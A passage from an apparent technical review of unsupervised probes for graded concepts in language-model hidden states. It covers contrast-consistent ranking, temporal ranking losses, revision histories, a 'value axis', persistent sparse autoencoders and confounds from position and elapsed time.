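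Suppose a probe gives Russia 0.9, Canada 0.6, Brazil 0.5 and India 0.1, which is the correct order by area. The scores for Canada and Brazil are only 0.1 apart, so this pair has a loss of 0.1. The other five pairs are at least 0.3 apart and have a loss of zero, so the total loss is 0.1. Gradient descent would then push the scores for Canada and Brazil further apart.

If the probe instead gives Brazil 0.9, India 0.6, Russia 0.5 and Canada 0.1, the order is wrong, but the total loss is still 0.1 because the four numbers are the same. All 24 ways of assigning these scores to the countries have the same loss. The probe's form does not rule out the wrong orders either. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 numbers, and a linear probe with 768 weights can usually give four items any scores.

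For one short list, the formula does not favour any order, although Stoehr and colleagues explain that the probe must find the order most consistent across all pairs. A correct ranking must therefore come from the hidden states and the training process. The prompt mentions size, which should make size prominent at the blank, and gradient descent most easily spreads items out along directions in which their hidden states already differ. If the countries differed more in fame than in size, a probe could rank them by fame with an equally low loss. Training one probe on many lists leaves fewer possible directions, because the same direction must separate the items in every list.

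The triplet loss compares two items with a third, called the anchor. With d for the distance between two scores, the loss for an anchor C is

L(A, B, C) = min( max(0, d(C,A) − d(C,B) + m), max(0, d(C,B) − d(C,A) + m) )

The triplet loss is zero if the anchor is closer to one item than to the other by at least 0.2. An extra term keeps the anchor from landing exactly on its nearer neighbour. In the correct ranking, Brazil's score of 0.5 is halfway between Russia's 0.9 and India's 0.1, so the loss for this triplet is 0.2, the highest possible value. The loss therefore discourages equal spacing even when the real differences are equal, which is another reason not to read the distances between scores as differences in degree.

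The listwise form considers the whole list at once. It uses ordinal regression, which places items on a scale divided by a series of thresholds. The probe has one direction w but several constants b₁, b₂ and so on, each no larger than the one before, and gives item n one score per constant:

s_n^k = σ(w·x_n + b_k)

For four items in four different ranks, the ideal scores are:

| Rank | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
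|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Column sum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A consistency term pushes the column sums towards 4, 3, 2 and 1. If two items took rank 3 and none took rank 2, the sums would be 4, 3, 3 and 1, so the third would be one too high. A confidence term adds min(s, 1 − s) for every entry, which pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. This loss also stays the same when items swap rows, so it requires a complete ranking but doesn't determine which one.

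### How well the rankings matched

Stoehr and colleagues tested CCR on six datasets. Three depend on general knowledge, and three on information in an accompanying text.

| Dataset | Lists | Average items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthFacts | 2 | 6.00 | Numbers by size |
| ScalarAdj | 38 | 4.47 | "Small", "smaller", "tiny", "microscopic" by intensity |
| WikiLists | 69 | 9.23 | Countries by area |
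| SynthContext | 2 | 6.00 | People by wealth, as stated in a text |
| Reviews | 805 | 5.00 | Product reviews by how favourable they are |
| EntSalience | 362 | 7.50 | People and organisations by prominence in a news passage |

The models were DeBERTa with 100 million parameters, GPT-2 with 124 million and MPT-7B with 7 billion. The researchers also prompted each model in three ways: to compare two items, to rate one item from 0 to 10, and to keep picking the top item from a list until none remained.

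With DeBERTa and GPT-2, CCR ranked items better than prompting. With MPT-7B, the gap was narrower, but CCR still did at least as well. The triplet loss was the best form of CCR overall. The listwise methods, which treat the list as a whole, had no such advantage and gave more variable results. Circular or mistaken answers did less damage than one might expect, because adding up wins can produce a correct ranking even when some comparisons are wrong. These results are from 2023 and from small models. Prompting improved with model size, so they are weak evidence that CCR would beat prompting on a current model.

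The scoring was also generous. CCR does not identify which end of a list is the top, so the researchers reversed a predicted order whenever this improved the result, and they did the same for prompting. If they chose the direction separately for each list, a random ordering of five items would average about 66% pairwise accuracy and a Kendall's τ of 0.33, instead of 50% and 0. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a middling score is closer to chance than it appears.

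To get an upper bound, the researchers trained and tested supervised probes on the same lists, using the correct order as labels. This shows whether a prompt lets the hidden states carry the order at all, but a probe can also score well by memorising the list. In a separate, fairer experiment, they trained CCR and supervised probes on three quarters of the lists and tested them on the rest. CCR was not far behind the supervised probes, particularly on datasets with few lists, where the supervised probes probably overfitted. The probes transferred best between similar lists, such as two sets of adjectives or two sets of reviews.

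### Judging two texts at a time

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later returned to the pairwise form with larger models, drawn from four families and ranging from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. A prompt might show the model two summaries and ask which is more coherent. One version of the prompt ends by asserting "Choice 1" and the other "Choice 2". The label-free probe is the first principal component of the differences within these pairs, the simpler alternative to CCS.

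Three of their datasets contain human ratings of summaries and stories for qualities such as coherence, fluency and surprise. Another three test common sense, such as choosing the more sensible ending for a story. They compared the probes with prompting the same model for its choice, once in each order, and averaging the two results to reduce bias towards the first or second position. The label-free probes did better in every case except with the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a model family, a probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one.

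Supervised probes trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons did even better, especially on text quality. Maiya and colleagues suggest this is because judgements of quality are more subjective, so labels help a probe match the raters' tastes. The gap was small on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, where both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

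When the probes moved to a new dataset, the label-free ones usually had the advantage. The researchers fitted probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five, with these ranges of F1:

| Tested on | Label-free probes | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM (news summaries) | 0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.76 | 0.58–0.77 |
| HANNA (short stories) | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.71 |
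| ROCStories (story endings) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| MCTACO (questions about time) | 0.95 | 0.67–0.96 |
| CaTeRS (order of events) | 0.78 | 0.62–0.77 |

The label-free probes performed about equally well whichever dataset supplied the training pairs. Their directions were also very similar across datasets, mostly with absolute cosines above 0.7, while the supervised directions had cosines close to zero. A direction that works equally well for fluent summaries and sensible story endings is unlikely to represent fluency. It more likely represents whether the asserted choice fits the question. If so, the graded concept enters only through the wording of the prompt, and the score reflects confidence that one text is more fluent than another rather than how fluent either text is. Maiya and colleagues left ratings of single texts to future work.

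### Lines, curves and separate axes

A linear probe for a graded concept works best if items with more of the concept lie further along some direction. Researchers can check this for concepts whose correct order they know. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, ran the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a set of adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic" through Qwen2.5-1.5B, one item at a time. For the digits, rank correlated at about 0.81 with position along the second principal component. The first component mostly separated "0" from the other digits. For the months the correlation was only 0.41, which makes sense because months form a cycle, and placing them in order on a line would put December far from January.

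Singh also used the known ranks to fit a direction for each of the three domains. The directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.2 and 0.2 at every layer. The model therefore does not seem to have one general direction for "more", and a probe for size probably would not measure severity. This evidence is only suggestive, because with a dozen items and more than a thousand dimensions, many directions fit equally well. Two fitted directions can therefore differ even if a shared one exists. Testing each direction on the other domains would be more informative.

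A toy experiment in the same work suggests why straight lines might form. Singh trained very small models only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order. At their best, the models could also order distant pairs that were absent from training, and the vectors for 15 items lay roughly on a line, with a correlation of 0.96 between position and rank. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. If each of three items must score at least 1 above the previous one, the shortest vectors that achieve this have scores of −1, 0 and 1 and no component off the line, which would add length without helping any comparison. The even spacing comes from the penalty and would appear even if the items' real differences were very unequal. In the trained models, the items at both ends lay further out than this argument predicts.

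Other ordered quantities produce less tidy shapes. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the hidden states for each value of a quantity and counted how many principal components explained 90% of the variance between the averages. One component was enough for the column of a table cell and for the nesting depth of brackets, although the averages lay along a curve. Indentation in computer code needed two or three, and the magnitude of numbers needed four or five, with no clear progression from small to large. Linear probes still predicted magnitude moderately well, explaining 54% to 69% of its variance on test data.

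The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical in direction, and much of the apparent line came from the difference between depth 0 and the rest. Based on four tasks, Bassi and Tomar tentatively propose that clean lines appear when a single token largely reveals the value, and that quantities which depend on several positions or on meaning have more complicated shapes. If they are right, severity and quality probably have complicated shapes too, because both depend on the meaning of a whole text. A linear probe could still recover an order, as it did for magnitude, but the order might be rough.

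### Projection onto anchor words

An older method names the two ends of the scale instead of searching for it. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, used GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur together, with one fixed vector per word whatever the context. To rank animals by size, they drew a line from "small" to "large" and projected each animal's vector onto it:

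s(horse) = horse · (large − small)

To depend less on the choice of words, they used three at each end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. The differences for the same feature were only loosely aligned. On average, each had a cosine of 0.533 with the average of the other eight, but only 0.095 with the average for a different feature, so different features had largely separate axes here too.

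Grand and colleagues compared the projections with ratings by groups of 25 people for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger or clothing by gender. The median correlation was 0.47, and correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. The projections put a median of 65% of pairs in the same order as the ratings, where chance is 50%. The median agreement among people on the order of pairs was 73%. The method needed the words at both ends of the line. With only the words for "more", the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the words for "less", it fell to zero.

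Anchor words settle the direction that CCR leaves open, because the researcher knows which end is "large". The researcher can assign values of the target concept to all six anchors without consulting the model, so by a strict definition the method is supervised. However, six words are a very small training set, and none of the items to be ranked needs a rating.

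## Learning a scale from order in time

Many texts come in sequences, such as a patient's notes or successive drafts of an essay. If a concept tends to increase along a sequence, the order of the texts gives a rough ranking without human labels. Because later texts should score higher, the order also shows which end of the scale is high, which contrast-consistent ranking does not.

### The temporal ranking loss

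To train a probe on order, a researcher takes two passages from the same sequence, runs each through the frozen model and scores both hidden states. With d for the later score minus the earlier one, the temporal ranking loss is

L = log(1 + exp(−d))

The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the later passage as the winner of every comparison. It is 0.13 if the later passage scores 2 higher, 0.69 if both score the same, and 1.31 if the later passage scores 1 lower.

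For a linear probe, d = w·(h_later − h_earlier), so the constant b cancels. Anything else, such as a patient's sex or an author's style, also cancels if it adds the same amount to every hidden state in a sequence. But the loss never compares two sequences, so if one patient is always sicker than another, nothing in the training requires the sicker patient's notes to score higher. The scores are therefore better suited to following one patient than to ranking many, unless a separate test shows that they can do both.

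Each gradient descent step moves w in the direction of h_later − h_earlier by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + exp(d)). This factor is 0.12 when d is 2, 0.50 when d is 0 and 0.73 when d is −1, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence.

A sequence of ten passages gives 45 pairs, but only nine of the 45 differences between hidden states are independent. For example, the change from the first passage to the third is the sum of the changes from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Each hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so with fewer than about 450 such sequences, a linear probe could usually put every training pair in the right order. A perfect score on those pairs would then be no evidence that the probe had found the concept.

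### Why a rough order can be enough

Patients have good days, so severity does not rise between every two notes. The probe can still find the right direction if three premises hold:

- The concept tends to rise along the sequence.
- The exceptions are unrelated to other features of the text.
- No other feature in the hidden states tracks time as well as the concept does.

Suppose severity rises by 1 in 70% of pairs and falls by 1 in the other 30%. The hidden states also reflect how formal each note is, and formality rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, independently of severity. Giving formality some weight would raise d for half the pairs and lower it by the same amount for the other half. Because the loss curve bends upwards, this would increase the average loss, so the best weight on formality is zero. The best weight on severity solves σ(w) = 0.7, which gives about 0.85. If severity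 rose in 90% of pairs, the best weight would be about 2.2. The pairs in which severity falls therefore make w shorter without changing its direction.

This probe orders every pair correctly by severity but only 70% of them correctly by time. A probe that ordered 95% of them correctly by time would measure severity less well, because it would have to rely on something other than severity.

The result changes if the exceptions have a common cause. Suppose severity falls only when a patient starts a new drug, and the note then mentions the drug. A feature for the drug rises by 1 in the 30% of pairs where severity falls and stays the same in the rest. A probe with a weight of 1 on severity and 2 on the drug gives d = 1 for every pair, and gradient descent eventually converges to this direction. The direction is 63 degrees from the severity direction, and a patient's score on it rises when a drug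 has made them better.

The probe would also shift away from severity if another feature, such as the date or the position in the sequence, tracked time more closely than severity does.

In *Leveraging Time Irreversibility with Order-Contrastive Pre-training*, Agrawal, Lang and colleagues (2021) make stricter assumptions about features that are either on or off. They assume that the useful features never switch off once they are on, much as the word "metastasis" tends to stay in a patient's notes once it has appeared. They also assume that, while these features stay the same, every other change is as likely as its reverse and so carries no information about order. They proved that, with enough pairs and one more technical condition, training on order then selects exactly the irreversible features. They must also assume that these features are the ones that matter for the eventual task, which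 unlabelled data cannot confirm.

### An illness, a story and a repair

An illness that only gets worse fits the premises best. *Chronological Contrastive Learning* uses X-rays of hands and feet from 778 people with rheumatoid arthritis, who had a median of four visits each. It begins by training an image network to place a patient's first X-ray closer to the second than to the third. The method ignores the time between visits because joint damage can stay the same for years and then suddenly worsen. A variant that used these intervals did significantly worse when few expert scores were available for the later, supervised stage.

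With expert scores from only five patients, the full method reached an intraclass correlation of 0.86 with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on the order of visits helped, since a network that skipped it reached 0.69. An illness that responds to treatment would fit the premises less well, because improvements would tend to coincide with mentions of the treatment.

A story whose tension peaks and then falls is a harder case. Suppose the tension in five chapters is 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2. The later chapter is tenser in six of the ten pairs, so there is still a slight upward trend. The other four pairs all include chapter 4 or 5, where the plot is being resolved. The number of answered questions in the plot may rise from start to finish, and so follow the order of the chapters more closely than tension does. A probe trained on such stories would probably measure how close a passage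 is to the ending. Training only on chapters before the peak would help, but someone would have to judge the tension to find the peak.

A repair that fails and restarts looks much better at first. Take a repair log with seven entries, in which the first attempt fails after the third entry:

| Entry | Progress | Attempt | Progress + 3 × attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
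| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Progress rises in 15 of the 21 pairs, stays the same in three and falls in three. But a probe that also detects the attempt number can order all 21 pairs correctly, as the last column shows. Its score keeps rising when the repair fails, so it would miss the failure, which a measure of progress should detect.

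### Progress and setbacks in video

Researchers in video and robotics have worked on this problem more than those who study text, because a robot that learns from demonstrations needs to know which actions helped. In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to rank frames from videos of expert play. They shuffled all the frames except the first, which served as a fixed starting point, so that the model couldn't simply rank each frame higher than the one before it. The model's reward was the Spearman correlation between its ranks and the true order.

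For almost all videos, the correlation with time exceeded 0.9 within 300 training steps. Transfer was less reliable. A model trained on the first level of Catrap, a puzzle game, reached 0.90 on that level and 0.60 on the second, but −0.12 on the third. A model can therefore track time closely on familiar material without providing a useful measure of progress on a closely related task.

The team then froze the ranking model and used it to train an agent to play. The agent's reward was the correlation between the predicted ranks and the actual order of its last 15 steps. If the agent undoes its own work, later frames look like earlier stages of the game and the reward falls, reaching −1 if the predicted order is fully reversed. The ranking model learned from expert videos in which every later frame was treated as better than the earlier ones. Two of the tested Catrap levels require the player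 to step back to escape a dead end, and there the assumption is reasonable because the retreat is progress. The assumption is wrong when an expert makes a mistake.

*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) handles setbacks by training a model on successful robot demonstrations played at varying speeds and sometimes in reverse. The model learns to predict how far each frame is from the first one shown. If the clip shows frames 100, 110, 130 and 120, the targets are proportional to 0, 10, 30 and 20. The method then computes a speed of progress from these predictions, which is about 1 at the average pace of the demonstrations, about 0 during a pause and negative when the task moves backwards. In a new video of T-shirt folding, the speed became strongly negative when the robot dropped the shirt, although nobody had labelled drops as setbacks. This is presumably because a shirt coming undone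 looks something like folding in reverse.

Yu and colleagues used the speeds to choose which parts of the demonstrations a robot should imitate. With demonstrations of up to 90 seconds, a robot that imitated everything folded 2 of 20 shirts within the time limit, and one that imitated only the selected third folded 19. With demonstrations of up to 120 seconds, which contained more hesitation, the results were 0 and 14. These results suggest that the speeds are useful for selecting what to imitate, but they don't test whether the speeds match human judgements of progress.

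Reversal would not help a linear probe on pairs of passages, because swapping both the passages and the target leaves the temporal ranking loss unchanged. WARP-RM can use reversal because its model receives 32 frames at once and can learn to recognize a change in direction.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods for judging robot behaviour. They point out that any score that rises with time will agree with the frame order of a successful demonstration, so agreement with frame order, a common test, cannot show that a score measures progress. They also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that the moment-by-moment scores tracked the course of each attempt more closely than they tracked the state of the task. Some methods in the survey teach models to recognise setbacks by training them on targets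 that fall, using reversed clips, simulated failures or retries marked by people, though the marked retries bring human labels back into the training.

### Evidence from text

For text, the closest equivalent of a demonstration is a revision history. In *Learning From Revisions*, Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021) collected claims from the debate website Kialo, where users suggest improvements and moderators accept or reject them. They assembled about 377,000 pairs, each containing an earlier and a later version of the same claim. They treated the later version as the better one and trained models to recognise it.

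Two of the researchers also checked whether quality really rises by judging 315 revisions. They found that 93% improved the claim and 2% made it worse, but they presumably knew which version came later, which could have influenced them. The moderators' decisions are also human judgements of quality, so although they make the upward trend more reliable, the data is not strictly label-free.

The best model picked the later version 77.7% of the time, compared with about 61% for always picking the longer one. Accuracy was 76% for consecutive versions and 81% for versions four revisions apart, which makes sense if small improvements add up. The model was correct on 89% of revisions that added or corrected links, but only 70% of those that clarified a claim. Part of what it learned may therefore be that later versions have links, which is a narrower concept than quality.

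*To Revise or Not to Revise* (2023), a follow-up study, found that training on pairs of versions further apart in the revision history made models better at detecting claims that need improvement. In the earlier study, adding such pairs to the training data had made little difference.

Agrawal and colleagues come closer to testing against human judgement. They took radiology notes from 82,839 people with cancer and trained a simple word-based model to tell whether two consecutive notes were in the right order. The model kept about 50 words and phrases, including "increased", "new" and "suspicious", but also "decreased" and "stable", which don't indicate worsening. These two words probably helped because a radiologist can call a mass "stable" only by comparing it with an earlier scan. A classifier later trained on labels can give "stable" a suitable weight, but a score trained only on order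 might count it as a sign of disease progression.

In a second experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained BERT on the time order of notes in about 158,000 pairs, froze it and fitted a linear layer to an oncologist's labels of whether each note indicated that the cancer had progressed. With labels from five patients, AUROC was 0.81, compared with about 0.59 for the original BERT and about 0.71 for a BERT trained to fill in missing words in the same kind of notes. Training on order therefore made cancer progression easier to read from the hidden states.

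The case for a label-free temporal probe on text is plausible but indirect, because neither study fits a probe to a frozen language model using order alone and then compares its scores with human ratings. Skitalinskaya and colleagues changed the weights of their best models and tested them against the order of revisions. Agrawal and colleagues tested their model against an expert, but they also changed its weights and used that expert's labels to fit the final layer.

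Other studies also use a frozen model but train probes to predict position in the text. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a reasoning text a token came from. Adding hidden states from the question did not consistently help, so most of the usable information was already in the current token's hidden state. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) also found a signal of progress through the reasoning phase, and shifted hidden states along it. They report that in some cases this cut the number of tokens to as little as a sixth while the answer stayed correct. The direction therefore seems to affect when the model finishes reasoning. However, "80% complete" here means that 80% of the text has been written, which can also be true of a failed attempt.

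### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal of value, which they define as the likelihood that the current strategy will succeed. They studied it mainly in Qwen3-8B, an open language model.

The researchers generated 300 conversations in which an assistant has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The assistant learns only whether each attempt was right. Eventually it discovers the rule, and then it gets every paragraph right on the first try. The researchers split the first paragraph after the discovery at the point where it satisfied the rule, such as the dash in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". They subtracted the average hidden state before that point from the average after it, then averaged these differences over all conversations to get the value axis.

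This resembles training on order, because success always comes after the attempt. Strictly speaking, it uses labels, because the researchers knew where each success occurred and treated a success that had just happened as a proxy for the likelihood of future success.

The axis separated tokens before and after success with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that were not used to compute it, but it might only track position in the paragraph. Tests on other tasks are more informative. Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked it whether its answer was correct. The hidden states lay further along the axis for "yes" than for "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis does not merely detect the word "yes". The position along the axis also dropped around when Qwen started to backtrack with words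 such as "Wait".

The results on code are harder to interpret. Correct solutions to 225 programming problems tended to lie further along the axis than damaged versions. The difference was largest for shuffled lines, next largest for variable names replaced with single letters, and smaller for bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables consistently does not make a program wrong, so the axis may partly reflect how familiar or readable the code looks rather than whether it works.

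To test whether the axis affects Qwen's behaviour, Jiang and colleagues changed the hidden states at layer 21 while the model was running:

h_new = h + αv

Here v is the value axis scaled to length 1, and α sets the direction and strength of the push. This technique is known as steering. With a positive α, Qwen more often predicted that a partial solution would turn out correct, backtracked less, and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. With a negative α, it expressed more doubt about its solutions, backtracked more, and wrote longer programs with rambling comments.

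The steering tests show that the direction causally influences behaviour. The results fit a direction that tracks confidence at least as well as one that tracks the real chance of success, because steering made Qwen more confident although its work was no better. Jiang and colleagues caution that a direction derived from one artificial game may include features specific to that game.

Another experiment suggests that the axis is not a pure estimate of success. The researchers trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word then ranked highest on the axis in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When they asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote fewer comments, although the word did not affect whether the program would work.

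### Persistence instead of order

Some concepts, such as the subject or tone of a text, have no trend but still change slowly. Methods based on persistence look for features whose values are similar at neighbouring tokens.

The scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 have the same average and spread, but the squared changes between neighbours add up to 1 in the first sequence and 5 in the second, so persistence favours the first. The scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 do equally well, so persistence does not determine which end of a scale is "more". Persistence also favours features that never change within a text, such as its author, whereas these features have no effect on the temporal ranking loss.

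Agrawal and colleagues argue that persistence suits some medical data poorly, because a patient's condition can change sharply between two visits. An earlier paper, *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (2015), learns a disease severity score from pairs of times when a patient was more and less ill, and also requires the score to change smoothly. The pairs can come from experts or from an automatic rule.

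In language models, recent work on persistence builds on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* both use about 16,000 features, with about 20 active per token. The network learns by reconstructing the hidden state from the active features, so it needs no labels. Unlike a probe, it is not trained to find one chosen concept, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat every token separately, and many of their features respond to details such as a full stop or a particular word.

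Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for slowly changing information. If z_t stands for these features at token t, the main part of their extra loss is

−log [ exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^{(j)})) ]

where s is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over the preceding tokens of all texts in the training batch, including the right one. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 with the token's real neighbour and 0.1 and 0.2 with tokens from two other texts. The loss is then about 0.67. If the features were the same everywhere, all three similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 1.10. The comparison with other texts therefore prevents the features from becoming constant, but it also rewards features that merely identify a text.

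The researchers tested the features on exam questions from many subjects, using Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. Labelled probes on the new features were better than probes on ordinary sparse autoencoders at predicting the subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at predicting parts of speech. The method makes slowly changing information easier to find, although the researchers chose the 20% figure in advance.

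In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption that tokens are independent. In two language models, the hidden states of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states also grew as the text went on. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into a part predictable from earlier ones and a new part orthogonal to it. Only the new part has to be sparse. The predictable part captured slower structure, such as the separate events in a story. For a graded concept, the split could help distinguish a lasting state from a sudden change, but it does not produce a scale by itself.

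*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lets the training determine how slowly each feature changes. Every feature has a running state h, which combines its previous state with its current activation a:

h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t

Each feature learns its own decay factor λ, between 0 and 0.999. With λ = 0.9, the effect of an activation halves in about seven tokens, and with λ = 0.99 it takes about 69. A feature gets a high λ if carrying its state forward helps to reconstruct later hidden states. Most features decay quickly, and a few decay slowly. A labelled probe on the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as one on features chosen using subject labels. The method adds one parameter per feature, about 16,000 in total. Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion for the same number of features and reconstructs hidden states less accurately.

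The running state mixes strength with recency, which is a disadvantage for graded concepts. With λ = 0.9, an activation of 1 from seven tokens ago and a current activation of 0.48 each contribute about 0.048. A moderate reading could therefore come from a severe symptom mentioned a while ago or a milder one mentioned just now.

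## Telling the concept apart from elapsed time

Anything that grows steadily along a sequence can satisfy the temporal ranking loss, even if it isn't the intended concept. The number of tokens so far grows more steadily than the severity of any illness, so a probe trained on order may end up measuring mostly the token count.

### Severity against position

Suppose each hidden state contains just two numbers, severity and position. Position rises by exactly 1 from one note to the next. Severity also rises by 1 on average, but it is noisy, rising by 3 half the time and falling by 1 the other half. If the score weights severity by a and position by b, the difference d between consecutive scores is either 3a + b or −a + b.

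A probe that uses only severity reaches its lowest average loss, 0.59, when a is about 0.45. Moving that weight to position makes d equal to 0.45 for every pair and lowers the loss to 0.49. The move helps at any weight because it removes the variation in d, which raises the average loss, without changing the average of d. Position also puts every pair in the right order, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as b grows. Increasing a doesn't have the same effect, because it raises the loss on pairs in which severity falls.

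Training often includes a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is 0.05(a² + b²), the fitted weights are about 0.26 for severity and 1.54 for position. With a penalty one tenth as strong, they are about 0.26 and 3.26. Even with the stronger penalty, the probe would give a patient a higher score after severity had dropped by 5 between two notes, because the drop lowers the score by about 1.3 while the later position raises it by about 1.54.

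The result depends on how strongly the hidden states reflect position. If position changed them by only 0.1 per note, the stronger penalty would give weights of about 0.40 and 0.41. Position would then add 0.04 to the score per note, and severity 0.40 on average, so the score would mostly follow severity. The result for a real model therefore depends on how much information about time its hidden states contain, and what kind.

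### Four kinds of time

One measure of elapsed time in a language model is a token's position, the number of tokens before it in the context. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of position in two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ran a list of 60,000 random English nouns through each model and divided it into 50-word segments. For each segment, they averaged the vectors stored by each attention head, one of the parallel units that bring in information from other positions. The first principal component of each head's averages gave a direction for that head.

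In some heads, the direction also ordered segments of a House of Commons transcript and of a novel whose sentences Pink and colleagues had shuffled in blocks of four. Random nouns have no plot or subject to develop, so the direction must reflect position. The models also use the direction. When the researchers asked them which of two passages from the novel came earlier, removing the direction from a single head lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%. Shuffling the novel made no significant difference.

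Llama models use rotary positional encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. The position signal persisted when the researchers switched this encoding off, and it was weak in an untrained model, so it seems to come from training.

The share of a text completed differs from position because it also depends on the text's final length. Token 2,000 is halfway through a text of 4,000 tokens but only a quarter of the way through one of 8,000. The linear probes in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, which predict which tenth of a reasoning text a token falls in, were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was only 13% to 25% on texts longer than 16,000 tokens, which were not in the training data.

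This drop would be expected if the probes partly estimate the share completed by dividing the current position by a typical length. Simple baselines that do only this were competitive with the probes. On texts generated with Qwen3-0.6B, dividing by an average or median length gave an error of about 24 percentage points, while the errors of six probes ranged from 19 to 30. Some error is unavoidable because the same partial text can continue to different lengths. When the researchers continued the same partial text eight times, the share completed deviated from its average by 3 to 7 points, depending on the model.

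*Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) had already shown this problem in video research. It tested five networks that predict what share of a video has elapsed. On two of three datasets, nearly all of them did at least as well with random noise in place of every frame. Networks with a memory could still count frames, and no network beat a baseline that only counted frames on those two datasets. On the third, which contains videos of gallbladder surgery, the images did help, and two networks slightly outperformed frame counting, possibly because the instruments in view reveal the stage of the operation.

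Calendar date is a property of the subject matter or of when somebody wrote the text. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied embeddings, the single vectors that some commercial models return for a whole text. They took the three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 that were furthest apart in time, and summed the three differences between paired embeddings to get a direction. Ranking the speeches along this direction gave a Kendall's τ with the true dates of 0.79 for one model and 0.59 for another. Among speeches by Republican presidents, the first model reached 0.87.

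The direction probably reflects changing topics rather than dates themselves. In a test on five years of news, directions of this kind ordered dates between those of the examples used to define them, but did not reliably order earlier or later ones. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that they found a gradual drift in content. In preliminary tests, a signal remained after they masked years, events and people's names. Deleting the dates from medical notes would therefore probably not remove this signal, since new drugs and changes in how doctors write could also reveal the year.

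Hidden states can also reflect when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each on questions and answers about different people with made-up names. Linear probes could then distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people not in the probes' training data. Accuracy was 50% when the researchers shuffled the probes' labels or skipped the six stages of training.

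Repeating an earlier stage at the end moved its people to the "recent" end of the direction, so the signal does not simply record when the model first saw them. Recency doesn't fully explain the signal either, because the probes still reached about 63% after 30 further passes over mixed data from all six stages, when the model had seen everyone equally recently. Most of the effect also remained when the researchers balanced the two groups on measures such as vector length and the model's confidence.

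This kind of time is probably the least troublesome for a temporal probe, because developers usually mix their training data instead of presenting it in chronological order. It could matter for sequences that extend past the end of the model's training. In the experiment, people who were not in the model's training data lay at the opposite end from those it was trained on most recently. A probe could similarly separate early documents that were in the training data from later ones that were not.

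### When position does as well as the probe

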